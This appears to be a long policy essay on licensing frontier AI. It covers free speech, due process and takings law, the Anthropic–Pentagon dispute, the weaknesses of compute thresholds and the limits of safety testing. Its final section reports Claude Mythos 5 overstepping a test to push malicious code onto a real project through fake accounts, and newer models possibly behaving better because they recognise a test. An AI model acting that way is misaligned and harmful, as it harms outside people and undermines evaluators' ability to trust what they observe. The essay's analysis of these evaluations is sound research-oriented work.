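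Maryland once required theaters to submit every film to a board of censors. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court held that such a board must approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed time. The court then has to decide quickly, and the board has to prove that the law doesn't protect the film. Other cases require clear standards, so that officials can't refuse people whose views they dislike. In a 1971 case about pictures that customs officers had seized as obscene, the Court allowed the government 14 days to go to court and the judge another 60 days to decide.

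Most proposals for licensing AI would fail this test if courts applied it in full. *Certified Safe* makes the developer prove that its model is safe, but *Freedman* puts the burden of proof on the censor. A scheme that let an agency block W-5 by staying silent would also fail. Anthropic's leaked draft comes closest to passing, because it would make the government go to court first.

But courts probably wouldn't apply the test in full. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), which concerned licenses for sex shops and similar businesses, three justices thought the city didn't have to go to court itself, because a business has good reason to fight for its license. *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) concerned permits for large events in parks. Because the city didn't consider what people planned to say there, it needed only adequate standards and the possibility of court review. Mark and Scher therefore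 expect approval regulation for AI to survive as an administrative form of prior restraint. That seems right for a license based on computing power or data center security, but less certain for one that depends on a model's output, where the burden of proof could still be a serious problem.

### Two refusals in court

The outcome of a speech case often depends on how closely the court examines the government's reasons. If a law restricts speech because of its content, judges normally apply strict scrutiny. The government then needs a compelling interest and has to show that no less restrictive measure would serve it. Intermediate scrutiny applies when a law restricts speech only as a side effect of some other aim. The government then needs an important interest, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A law that doesn't restrict speech needs only a rational basis,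 and the government nearly always wins.

Suppose the licensing board asks 40 people with no training in biology to plan the steps for making a dangerous virus. They get 15 percent of the steps right with a search engine and 45 percent with Wexford's model, W-5. The board refuses to let Wexford release the model.

Wexford would argue for strict scrutiny because the board objected to the information in W-5's answers. The government could easily show a compelling interest in preventing mass murder. It would also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups training and expert advice. The challengers wanted to teach the groups peaceful skills, such as how to petition the United Nations. The Court examined the law closely but gave considerable weight to the government's judgment about the danger.

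The dispute would then be about alternatives. If a filter could block nearly all the dangerous answers, the government would have to explain why it was also withholding W-5's help with tax returns. Another option might be to release the full version only to biologists whose identity Wexford had checked. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify their users' ages, so it accepts some checks on who may read what. But that case concerned material that the state may lawfully keep from children, whereas virology textbooks are legal for everyone. The board should win if it tested the filter and found that amateurs could get past it, but it could well lose if it never considered a filter.

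The second refusal concerns W-6, the next model, which Wexford wants to train with 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Congress has forbidden any training run above 10^27. Officials refuse without considering what W-6 would output, and they would also refuse a climate model that exceeded the limit. A judge who regarded training as mere conduct would ask only whether the limit was rational, but one who thought it burdened speech would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, as the Supreme Court did in the TikTok case. Under that test, Wexford's best argument would be that the limit stops safe models along with dangerous ones, and the government would need evidence that larger runs are more dangerous.

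| Level of scrutiny | W-5, refused after the bioweapons test | W-6, refused over the compute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Government wins | Government wins |
| Intermediate | Government probably wins | Government probably wins if it can show that the limit reduces the danger |
| Strict | Depends on whether a filter or a narrower release would work | Government probably loses, because the limit also stops harmless models |

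The board knows far more about the danger of W-5 than officials know about W-6, yet the refusal of W-6 might be easier to defend because it isn't based on content. Free speech law could therefore lead legislators to choose crude limits on size, even if testing finished models would make people safer.

### Refusals as punishment

Officials can also give a safety reason for a refusal when their real motive is to punish a critic. Two courts considered this problem in 2026, after the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and reached opposite conclusions.

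Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use it for every lawful purpose. On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would apply the label, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth ordered the label and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company.

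The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided the San Francisco case on August 27 in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A company that claims retaliation has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same thing without the speech, not merely that it could have.

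Lin found that the government had failed to prove this. Hegseth had publicly accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance". The Pentagon's only justification was a four-page memo, in which it complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the company has no access to its models once the Pentagon has installed them. Lin also thought it odd that Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security a few days before he called it a threat. She canceled the label and barred the government from enforcing the related orders.

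On September 25 the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the label under the other statute by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company favored more regulation of AI (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). He noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the statute doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

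Lin's ruling was still in effect after that decision. The government's appeal of her earlier temporary order, issued in March, was pending in October, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its other case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Congress may also settle the matter. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that a defense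 bill would forbid the Pentagon to apply the label to an American company for declining contract terms.

Neither ruling was about a license, but Lin's is more relevant to one. The government has more freedom when it chooses its own suppliers than when it regulates what others may do. Lin thought the Pentagon had gone well beyond choosing a supplier, because it had also tried to cut Anthropic off from companies' private business. An agency that refused to let Wexford sell W-5 to anyone would clearly be acting as a regulator. But the D.C. Circuit's decision shows that some judges will accept a national security explanation even when the officials involved have made hostile public statements.

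Precise standards would protect an honest agency as well as the applicant. Suppose Wexford's chief executive attacks the licensing board in a newspaper, and two weeks later the board refuses to license W-5. If W-5 had failed a published test, and the board had refused every other model that failed it, the board could show that the article made no difference. If the board said only that it no longer trusted Wexford, its explanation would look much like the Pentagon's memo.

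Informal pressure can be illegal too. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a New York regulator may not coerce insurers into dropping a gun rights group to suppress its views. A request like the one OpenAI received before it released GPT-5.6 would be lawful if officials were really worried about the model. A developer that suspected another motive would have to prove it, and might have little evidence if officials made the request by phone.

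### When does a developer have a right to a hearing?

Lin also ruled that the government had violated due process by damaging Anthropic's reputation and taking away its right to compete for federal work without telling the company what the accusation was or letting it reply. A reply would have been useful, because Anthropic could have explained that it had no access to installed models. The D.C. Circuit disagreed here too, finding that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion.

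A developer refused a license may have nothing that due process protects. Under *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), people have a property right in a government benefit only if the law entitles them to it. Wexford would therefore have no such right before it applied. It also couldn't demand its own hearing on whether Congress should require licenses, because general laws don't require individual hearings.

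Once Wexford had applied, its rights would depend on the wording of the law. If the law required the board to approve any model that passed five listed tests, Wexford would have a strong claim to approval once W-5 had passed all five. If the board could refuse any model "in the public interest", Wexford would probably have no entitlement. Giving the board that much discretion would reduce the risk of due process claims but create a free speech risk, because free speech law forbids wide discretion in a license for speech. Mark and Scher consider the due process risk negligible overall, but advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins.

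After approval, Wexford would have much firmer rights. The board would normally need to give Wexford notice and a chance to respond before revoking a license it depended on. In an emergency, the board could act first. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness racing trainer after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The Supreme Court allowed the state to suspend him without a prior hearing, but required a prompt one afterward. If W-5 were attacking hospitals, the board could stop it at once and hear Wexford's objections within days.

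Secret evidence doesn't remove these rights. The president ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon, and in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) the D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. In August 2026 the same court applied a similar rule to Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company.

These cases suggest that Anthropic could have challenged the way Commerce handled Fable 5. If officials really feared an imminent cyberattack, a court might at first have accepted the 90-minute deadline and evidence that Anthropic described as only verbal. If officials had still put nothing in writing after a week, that would have been harder to justify. But courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries, so Anthropic might have had to base its claim on lost business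 inside the United States.

### Idle chips and revoked licenses

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. The 69-day training run for W-5 would cost about $166 million, at $2.4 million a day for chips. If the board then refused to license the model, Wexford would want the government to pay for its loss.

Wexford would probably get no compensation. When a regulation reduces the value of property without seizing it, courts consider how large the loss is, whether the owner could reasonably have expected to use the property that way, and what kind of action the government has taken. Wexford would have known when it started training that it needed a second license for release. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to compensate people when it banned them from selling eagle feathers they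 already owned. They could still keep the feathers, just as Wexford could keep W-5.

A claim over idle chips would be weaker, because Wexford could use them for other work or rent them out. Even if it couldn't, a temporary ban isn't automatically a taking, as the Supreme Court held in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) against landowners who had been unable to build for 32 months. A claim over a revoked license would also be weak. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), a federal appeals court refused to compensate a company that had lost its permits to import semiautomatic rifles, because it had never had a property right in importing them. The government can therefore be required to hold a hearing before revoking a license even if it doesn't owe compensation for the loss.

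Wexford would have a better claim if officials physically seized the weights, as the Center for AI Policy's model bill would allow in an emergency. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court ordered compensation for farmers who had to hand over part of their raisin crop. The government would answer that it was removing a danger to the public, which it can often do without paying. Trade secrets could be a more practical problem. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court held that the government may owe compensation for revealing data a pesticide company submitted under a promise of secrecy. A licensing agency that collected developers' code and test results would have to keep similar promises.

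### Europe

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, writes that the dispute could not have happened in the same way in Europe. A developer there would rely less on free speech and more on proportionality, the rule that an official measure must go no further than its purpose requires. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects expression, property and the freedom to conduct a business, but the EU may limit all of them for a good enough reason. The Charter also gives companies a right to be heard, to see their file and to receive reasons before officials act against them.

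If the European Commission told Wexford to withdraw W-5, Wexford could challenge the measure in the EU's General Court within two months and ask the court to suspend it in the meantime. The Commission might argue that nobody can challenge a mere "request" under Article 93, but a judge would probably consider the fine for ignoring it.

The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, goes further than American courts in treating licenses as property. In *Tre Traktörer v. Sweden* (1989), local officials had revoked a restaurant's license to serve alcohol. The judges held that the license was one of the restaurant's possessions, but that Sweden was entitled to revoke it. Sweden lost on another point, because the restaurant could not challenge the decision in court.

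## Does a compute threshold catch the dangerous systems?

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP catches some dangerous systems, but it already misses most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. Better training methods will let developers build more and more dangerous systems below the threshold. Lawmakers still have good reason to start with compute, because most of the alternatives either can be measured only after training or depend on facts about the company that reveal little about a particular model.

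### The case for a threshold

Compute can trigger a training license before a run begins, because the developer already knows how much the run will use. It is also easy to check. Officials can compare the figure Wexford reports with the chips it has reserved and the length of the run, while a safety test could take experts months.

A threshold also exempts most developers, because large runs are expensive. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a 10^26 FLOP run costs about $139 million and a 10^25 run about $14 million. No university laboratory will cross the higher threshold by accident, and a small company can tell without a lawyer that it is exempt.

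No research finding ties 10^26 FLOP to catastrophic risk, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. California legislators used the number in SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. Laws often rely on rough proxies, such as a minimum driving age as a measure of judgment. The driving age works tolerably because 16-year-olds are much the same from one year to the next. A compute threshold is less reliable because the relation between compute and ability changes every few months.

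### What better methods do to a fixed number

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. If a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, then after t years it takes

compute needed = 10^26 / 6^t

After one year this is about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. It falls below 10^25 when 6^t reaches 10, after about 1.3 years, or 15 months. W-5's run takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is only slightly above a 10^26 threshold, so a rival that waited about five weeks for better methods could build an equally capable model just below the threshold.

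The answer depends heavily on the rate. Only the sixfold figure in this table is a research estimate, and the other two are assumptions for comparison.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | Time until the capability takes less than 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 15 months |
| 20-fold | 5 × 10^24 | 9 months |

Progress may have sped up in 2026. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

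Multiplying the sixfold gain by seven would be a mistake because the chart doesn't isolate efficiency. Loss also falls when a developer spends more compute or uses more data. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once, which would be a single jump. METR also noted that a broad index of model capabilities had not accelerated to the same degree, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the recent disclosures. Fifteen months is therefore a reasonable central figure, though there is a real chance that it is too long.

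The formula is less trustworthy far below the threshold. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many new methods save a lot of compute in large runs and almost none in small ones. In his made-up example, a method improves efficiency fourfold at 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1-fold at 10^20. This hardly affects the step from 10^26 to 10^25, but it is a serious problem for extending the formula to conclude that a hobbyist will train today's best model with 10^20 FLOP in less than eight years.

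### Models already below the line

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Many had used considerably less. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) pointed out that these totals include reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

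California's SB 53 requires a report when a developer releases a frontier model, but its 10^26 FLOP threshold excludes a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic would remain a "frontier developer" as long as it had trained at least one model above the threshold, but a new company that reached the frontier through runs of 9 × 10^25 would have no duties under the law's frontier rules. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any run above 10^26, even if nothing slowed its research. The developer would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

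The gap would also weaken the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act, which covers only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. If Wexford had trained W-5 with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and the model had then attacked the hospital chain, the Secretary of Commerce could not use the bill's procedure to stop it. Officials might send an is-informed letter instead, because the bill restricts other federal powers only where they concern frontier models. Wexford would then lose the hearing and deadlines that the bill gives developers in its position.

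These problems don't make the threshold useless, because even if "most" models fall below it, the strongest may not. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 FLOP. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26, and methods discovered since then are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 to match it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, the highest figure in its database, which Our World in Data published. About half of the notable models in the database have no compute figure, including many recent leading ones, so outsiders can't tell what share of the frontier a 10^26 law would cover.

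### A threshold that can only rise

Someone has to be able to lower a threshold if falling compute needs make it too high. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act, the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could only "increase" it. The official would have to review the threshold at least every two years and publish a decision on whether to raise it. At the sixfold annual rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall 36-fold in two years.

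The clause is hard to reconcile with the bill's criteria, which direct the official to set a threshold that covers the models that pose a catastrophic risk, and to take better algorithms into account. If meeting those criteria required a threshold of 10^25, the official would have to ask Congress to change the law. If the official lowered the threshold by regulation instead, a developer that challenged the change would almost certainly win.

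Any fixed threshold will catch more developers over time, because the compute used for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives this as the reason for SB 53's annual review. California's technology department must consider each year whether the law's definitions still fit frontier AI, but it can only make recommendations to the legislature. The EU's arrangement is the most flexible, because the European Commission can raise or lower the AI Act's threshold without a new act of parliament.

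### Ability that the training total leaves out

A model can do more if it has longer to think or more attempts at a problem. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, along with a much smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP.

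Suppose a model breaks into a certain kind of network in 2 percent of its attempts. A regulator who looked only at training would see a model that nearly always fails, but an attacker who runs it 100 times has an 87 percent chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.98^100). If the model has 400 billion parameters and each attempt takes a million tokens, the 100 attempts use about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly two millionths of the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP it took to train the example model of that size.

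Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that neither the EU threshold nor the one in Executive Order 14110 imposed any duty based on compute used at run time. He suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability needing 10^26 training FLOP in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in one that samples and reasons more. Repeated attempts help most when the user can tell which one worked, as with breaking into a computer but usually not with giving sound medical advice.

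A license that covered only the training run would also miss whatever ability customers add by connecting the model to tools.

Reinforcement learning poses a different problem, since American laws do count the compute it uses. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capabilities. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best scores began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, about when developers began to concentrate on this kind of training. In 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan cited estimates that reinforcement learning and other late-stage training took 10 to 20 percent of a model's training compute. If a modest amount of extra compute can bring a large gain in ability, two models with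 the same FLOP count can differ greatly in ability.

Distillation lets a developer avoid the count almost entirely, because a small model can pick up some of W-5's skills without a repeat of its training run. The FRONTIER Act counts the original run and any later changes "to a preceding foundation model", but it doesn't mention compute that went into a separate model whose answers served as training data. Read literally, the bill would treat two startups very differently:

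- One downloads a published model that took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and spends another 10^22 adjusting it. It now has a frontier model, though most of the bill's duties would not apply to so small a company.
- The other uses the same model's answers to train a new model with 10^24 FLOP. Its model is not covered, however much it has learned from the larger one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan list further questions a legal definition has to settle. A training run may fail and restart from an earlier checkpoint, and it isn't clear whether the repeated work counts twice. If a model keeps learning from its users, all the compute used to run it might count as training. A covered model might also produce a much more efficient design, which the developer then uses for models below the threshold. States could answer these questions differently, so the same model could be a frontier model in California but not in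 New York.

Even the basic unit of compute, the operation, is imprecise. Developers can save time by training with shorter, less exact numbers. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that Epoch AI's figures count an operation on short numbers the same as one on long numbers. Two developers could therefore do work of equal value and report different totals.

### 10^25 or 10^26?

The obvious fix is to lower the threshold. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has asked since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, which would bring many more of its own models under the rules. The company's leaked draft bill used the same threshold. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, attacked the bill on October 17, writing that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought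 some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to companies truly at the frontier.

Supporters of stricter rules argue that a threshold of 10^25 is too high. SB 27, the California bill that would limit how developers use AI for AI research, exempts models trained with that much compute or less. Lifland and colleagues would remove or revise the exemption because they think methods are probably improving so fast that a new model below the threshold could outperform the older, larger models that developers may use during the bill's waiting period.

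That claim holds only if methods improve faster than the sixfold estimate. At the sixfold rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.4 in six months, so a new model just under 10^25 could match a six-month-old model of 2.4 × 10^25. Methods would have to improve 100-fold a year for it to match a six-month-old model of 10^26. Still, Kaplan's disclosure makes the worry more credible, because the older models may be much smaller than people had assumed.

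Sacks is right that many startups will be able to afford a 10^25 run, which costs about $14 million at the prices above and will get cheaper. But the models those startups build will be much more capable. At the sixfold rate, a 10^25 run in December 2028 would match a 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP run now. If Nesov's guess about Fable 5 is right, a small company could then train a model at least as capable as the one the government forced offline in June 2026.

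The dispute is therefore about whether a dangerous capability stays dangerous once it is no longer new. Software companies can use a powerful model to find and fix their own weaknesses, so hacking skills that alarmed officials in 2026 may do less harm in 2028. In that case a regulator could safely raise the threshold as the frontier advances. But people can't be patched the way software can, and a model that can help an amateur make a dangerous virus will be nearly as threatening in 2028 as it is today. For that danger the threshold should fall. A single threshold can't both rise and fall, and the FRONTIER Act in effect treats every danger as one that lessens with time.

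A test based on company size would answer much of Sacks's complaint, because it would spare startups most of the paperwork. But their models would then go largely unexamined, and a virus designed with a startup's model would be just as deadly as one designed with a large company's.

### Other ways to decide who is covered

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Very large runs, before they begin | Efficient or distilled models, and ability gained at run time |
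| Threshold that falls each year | A given capability as it becomes cheaper to train | Ability gained at run time; after a few years, it also covers small developers |
| Revenue | Companies that can easily afford compliance | Laboratories with rich investors and few sales |
| Research spending | A large developer's whole program, including small models and internal use | Cheap copies made by small companies |
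| Capability test | Dangerous models of any size | Models nobody has tested, and all models before training |
| Pretraining loss | Strong models before reinforcement learning | Gains from later training and run-time compute |

Lowering the threshold sixfold a year would be the most direct way to keep up with better training methods, but the threshold would soon become unmanageable. If it started at 10^26 operations, it would fall to about 4.6 × 10^23 after three years. Thousands of organizations could carry out a run of that size, which would cost around $640,000 at assumed current prices and take 100 chips about four and a half months. A compute threshold can restrict a given capability to licensed developers for a few years at most, which is useful if governments use that time to prepare for the capability's spread.

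Spending tests avoid the problem of counting operations. According to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and would cover a company that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on any one model. Five million dollars buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP at the same assumed prices, so the bill would reach models trained with well below 10^25 FLOP while leaving out small companies. Accountants already know how to audit spending, though companies would argue over which salaries and chips count as AI research.

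Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the developer itself once its yearly spending on AI research or compute passes some level. They compare this with banking and insurance, where products change too fast for regulators to write rules around each one. Under this approach, regulators would not have needed to measure o1-mini's training compute to cover it. The rules could also cover matters that no model-based test can address, such as whether the company protects its secret training methods or would notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems.

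A spending test works less well for a training license, because it identifies who must apply but not which runs need permission. A large developer may run thousands of small experiments a year, and an agency could not judge each one. It could instead license the company and require it to describe its largest or most unusual projects in advance. The developer would then largely decide which projects count as unusual.

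A capability test comes closest to measuring what lawmakers care about, but a model has to exist before anyone can test it. This is a serious problem if the license covers training, but a minor one if it covers only release. Extensive tests for every developer would burden thousands of harmless projects, so even at release officials would need a simple first screen to decide who must run them, and compute is a reasonable one. Ansari likewise concludes that thresholds are useful for deciding which models to examine but can't govern what happens after training.

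OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers pace themselves with limits based partly on pretraining loss. Developers can measure this loss before reinforcement learning begins, and it reflects better methods as well as more compute. Kaplan values it as a research tool but objects to using it as the basis for a limit. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on the capability index (137 against 149). A limit set between those losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

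Developers could also make their loss look worse with little effect on sales, because customers don't pay for low loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be extremely capable without using the letter "Z", though it would predict ordinary text badly. They would still accept a loss limit as one part of a larger system.

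Any limit on pretraining may also push developers toward heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. 机器之心 reports that in Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, the larger ones misbehaved less, with scores from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls the result preliminary, since Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested. If a compute threshold counts all training, developers can't avoid it just by moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning, but they still have a reason to favor whichever method gains the most ability per operation.

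Adding other triggers to a compute threshold catches more developers only if meeting any one of them is enough. The FRONTIER Act's duties for large developers apply only to a company that has crossed 10^26 FLOP and also meets tests of revenue and spending. A company that spent $20 billion on AI but kept every run at 9 × 10^25 FLOP would escape these duties. So would a laboratory with $5 billion from investors and almost no revenue, even if it had trained a much larger model. SB 27 has a similar weakness if, as Lifland and colleagues read it, its $1 billion spending test counts only research on models above 10^25 FLOP.

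Joining the tests with "or" would close these gaps. A law could cover any developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations or spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI. It could also let officials add a smaller model when evaluations show a dangerous capability. Some harmless projects would be covered too, but the burden on them would be small if they only had to register at first.

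The EU already has part of this design. Developers can contest the presumption at 10^25, and the Commission can designate a model below that level on grounds such as its test results or number of users. But the Commission has to know about a smaller model before it can designate it, and it may have little reason to look for one that a developer keeps for internal use.

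## Can a regulator tell that a system is unsafe, and be trusted to decide?

A compute threshold only determines which models officials examine. They still have to judge whether each one is safe enough, and tests alone can't settle that. A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but when testers don't find one, better testers might have. Officials will therefore sometimes approve unsafe models and refuse safe ones, and applicants will want to know who made the decision and whom it favored.

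### What a test can prove

Suppose testers ask W-5 to break into a simulated company network. Success shows that it can do so, but failure shows only that it couldn't with the tools, time and instructions they gave it.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) show how much those conditions matter. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and that models got further when they had more tokens. A later version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed an attack on a simulated industrial plant, which no earlier model had done, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

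Extra software can make a weak model perform like a stronger one. The consulting firm Booz Allen ranked 18 models by their ability to break into networks, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th. The ranking no longer held once Sonnet 5 was paired with an inexpensive program, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. An official who approved Sonnet 5 because it ranked low would have known little about what customers could do with it.

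Tests also go out of date quickly. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all the longest tasks in one AISI test set, so the set could no longer measure the limits of their abilities. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a well-defended company network with no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never got in, while the two newer models got in on every run they completed.

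Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 completed runs of the Zero Energy test, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and needed 15.4 hours and $168. A licensing board that had adopted Zero Energy as its hardest test would have had to replace it after one use.

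Even a positive result in AISI's test doesn't show that a customer could make the public version of a model break into a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, that no security team was defending the network, and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A board would have to test the safeguards separately, and the dispute over Fable 5's jailbreak shows how far a developer and a government can disagree about the results.

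OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a rating it uses for models that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. It released the model anyway, with safeguards, and AISI published its results about two weeks later. A board that enforced a capability limit would have refused the release, but one that accepted a good enough safety case could have approved it on the same evidence.

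Clean test results are also less reassuring when a model has many users. Suppose a model does nothing dangerous in 300 independent trials. It could still behave dangerously in 1 percent of tasks, because a model with that rate has about a 5 percent chance of passing all 300 trials (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). At a million tasks a day, that rate would mean 10,000 dangerous acts a day. The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as in tests.

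### Models that recognize a test

That assumption is becoming harder to defend. In July 2026 AISI ran seven models through a hacking challenge, 122 runs in total, with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. In 10 of the runs, a model acted against real people or organizations unconnected to the exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Those 17 came from 9 of the model's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

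AISI then built 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether other models would do the same. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
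| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

An official could not tell from these figures alone whether Anthropic had fixed the problem after Mythos 5. Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to write in their reasoning that they might be in a test of their conduct, which Mythos 5 did in only 2 percent of its runs. Better training may have made the newer models safer, or they may have behaved better because they recognized the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

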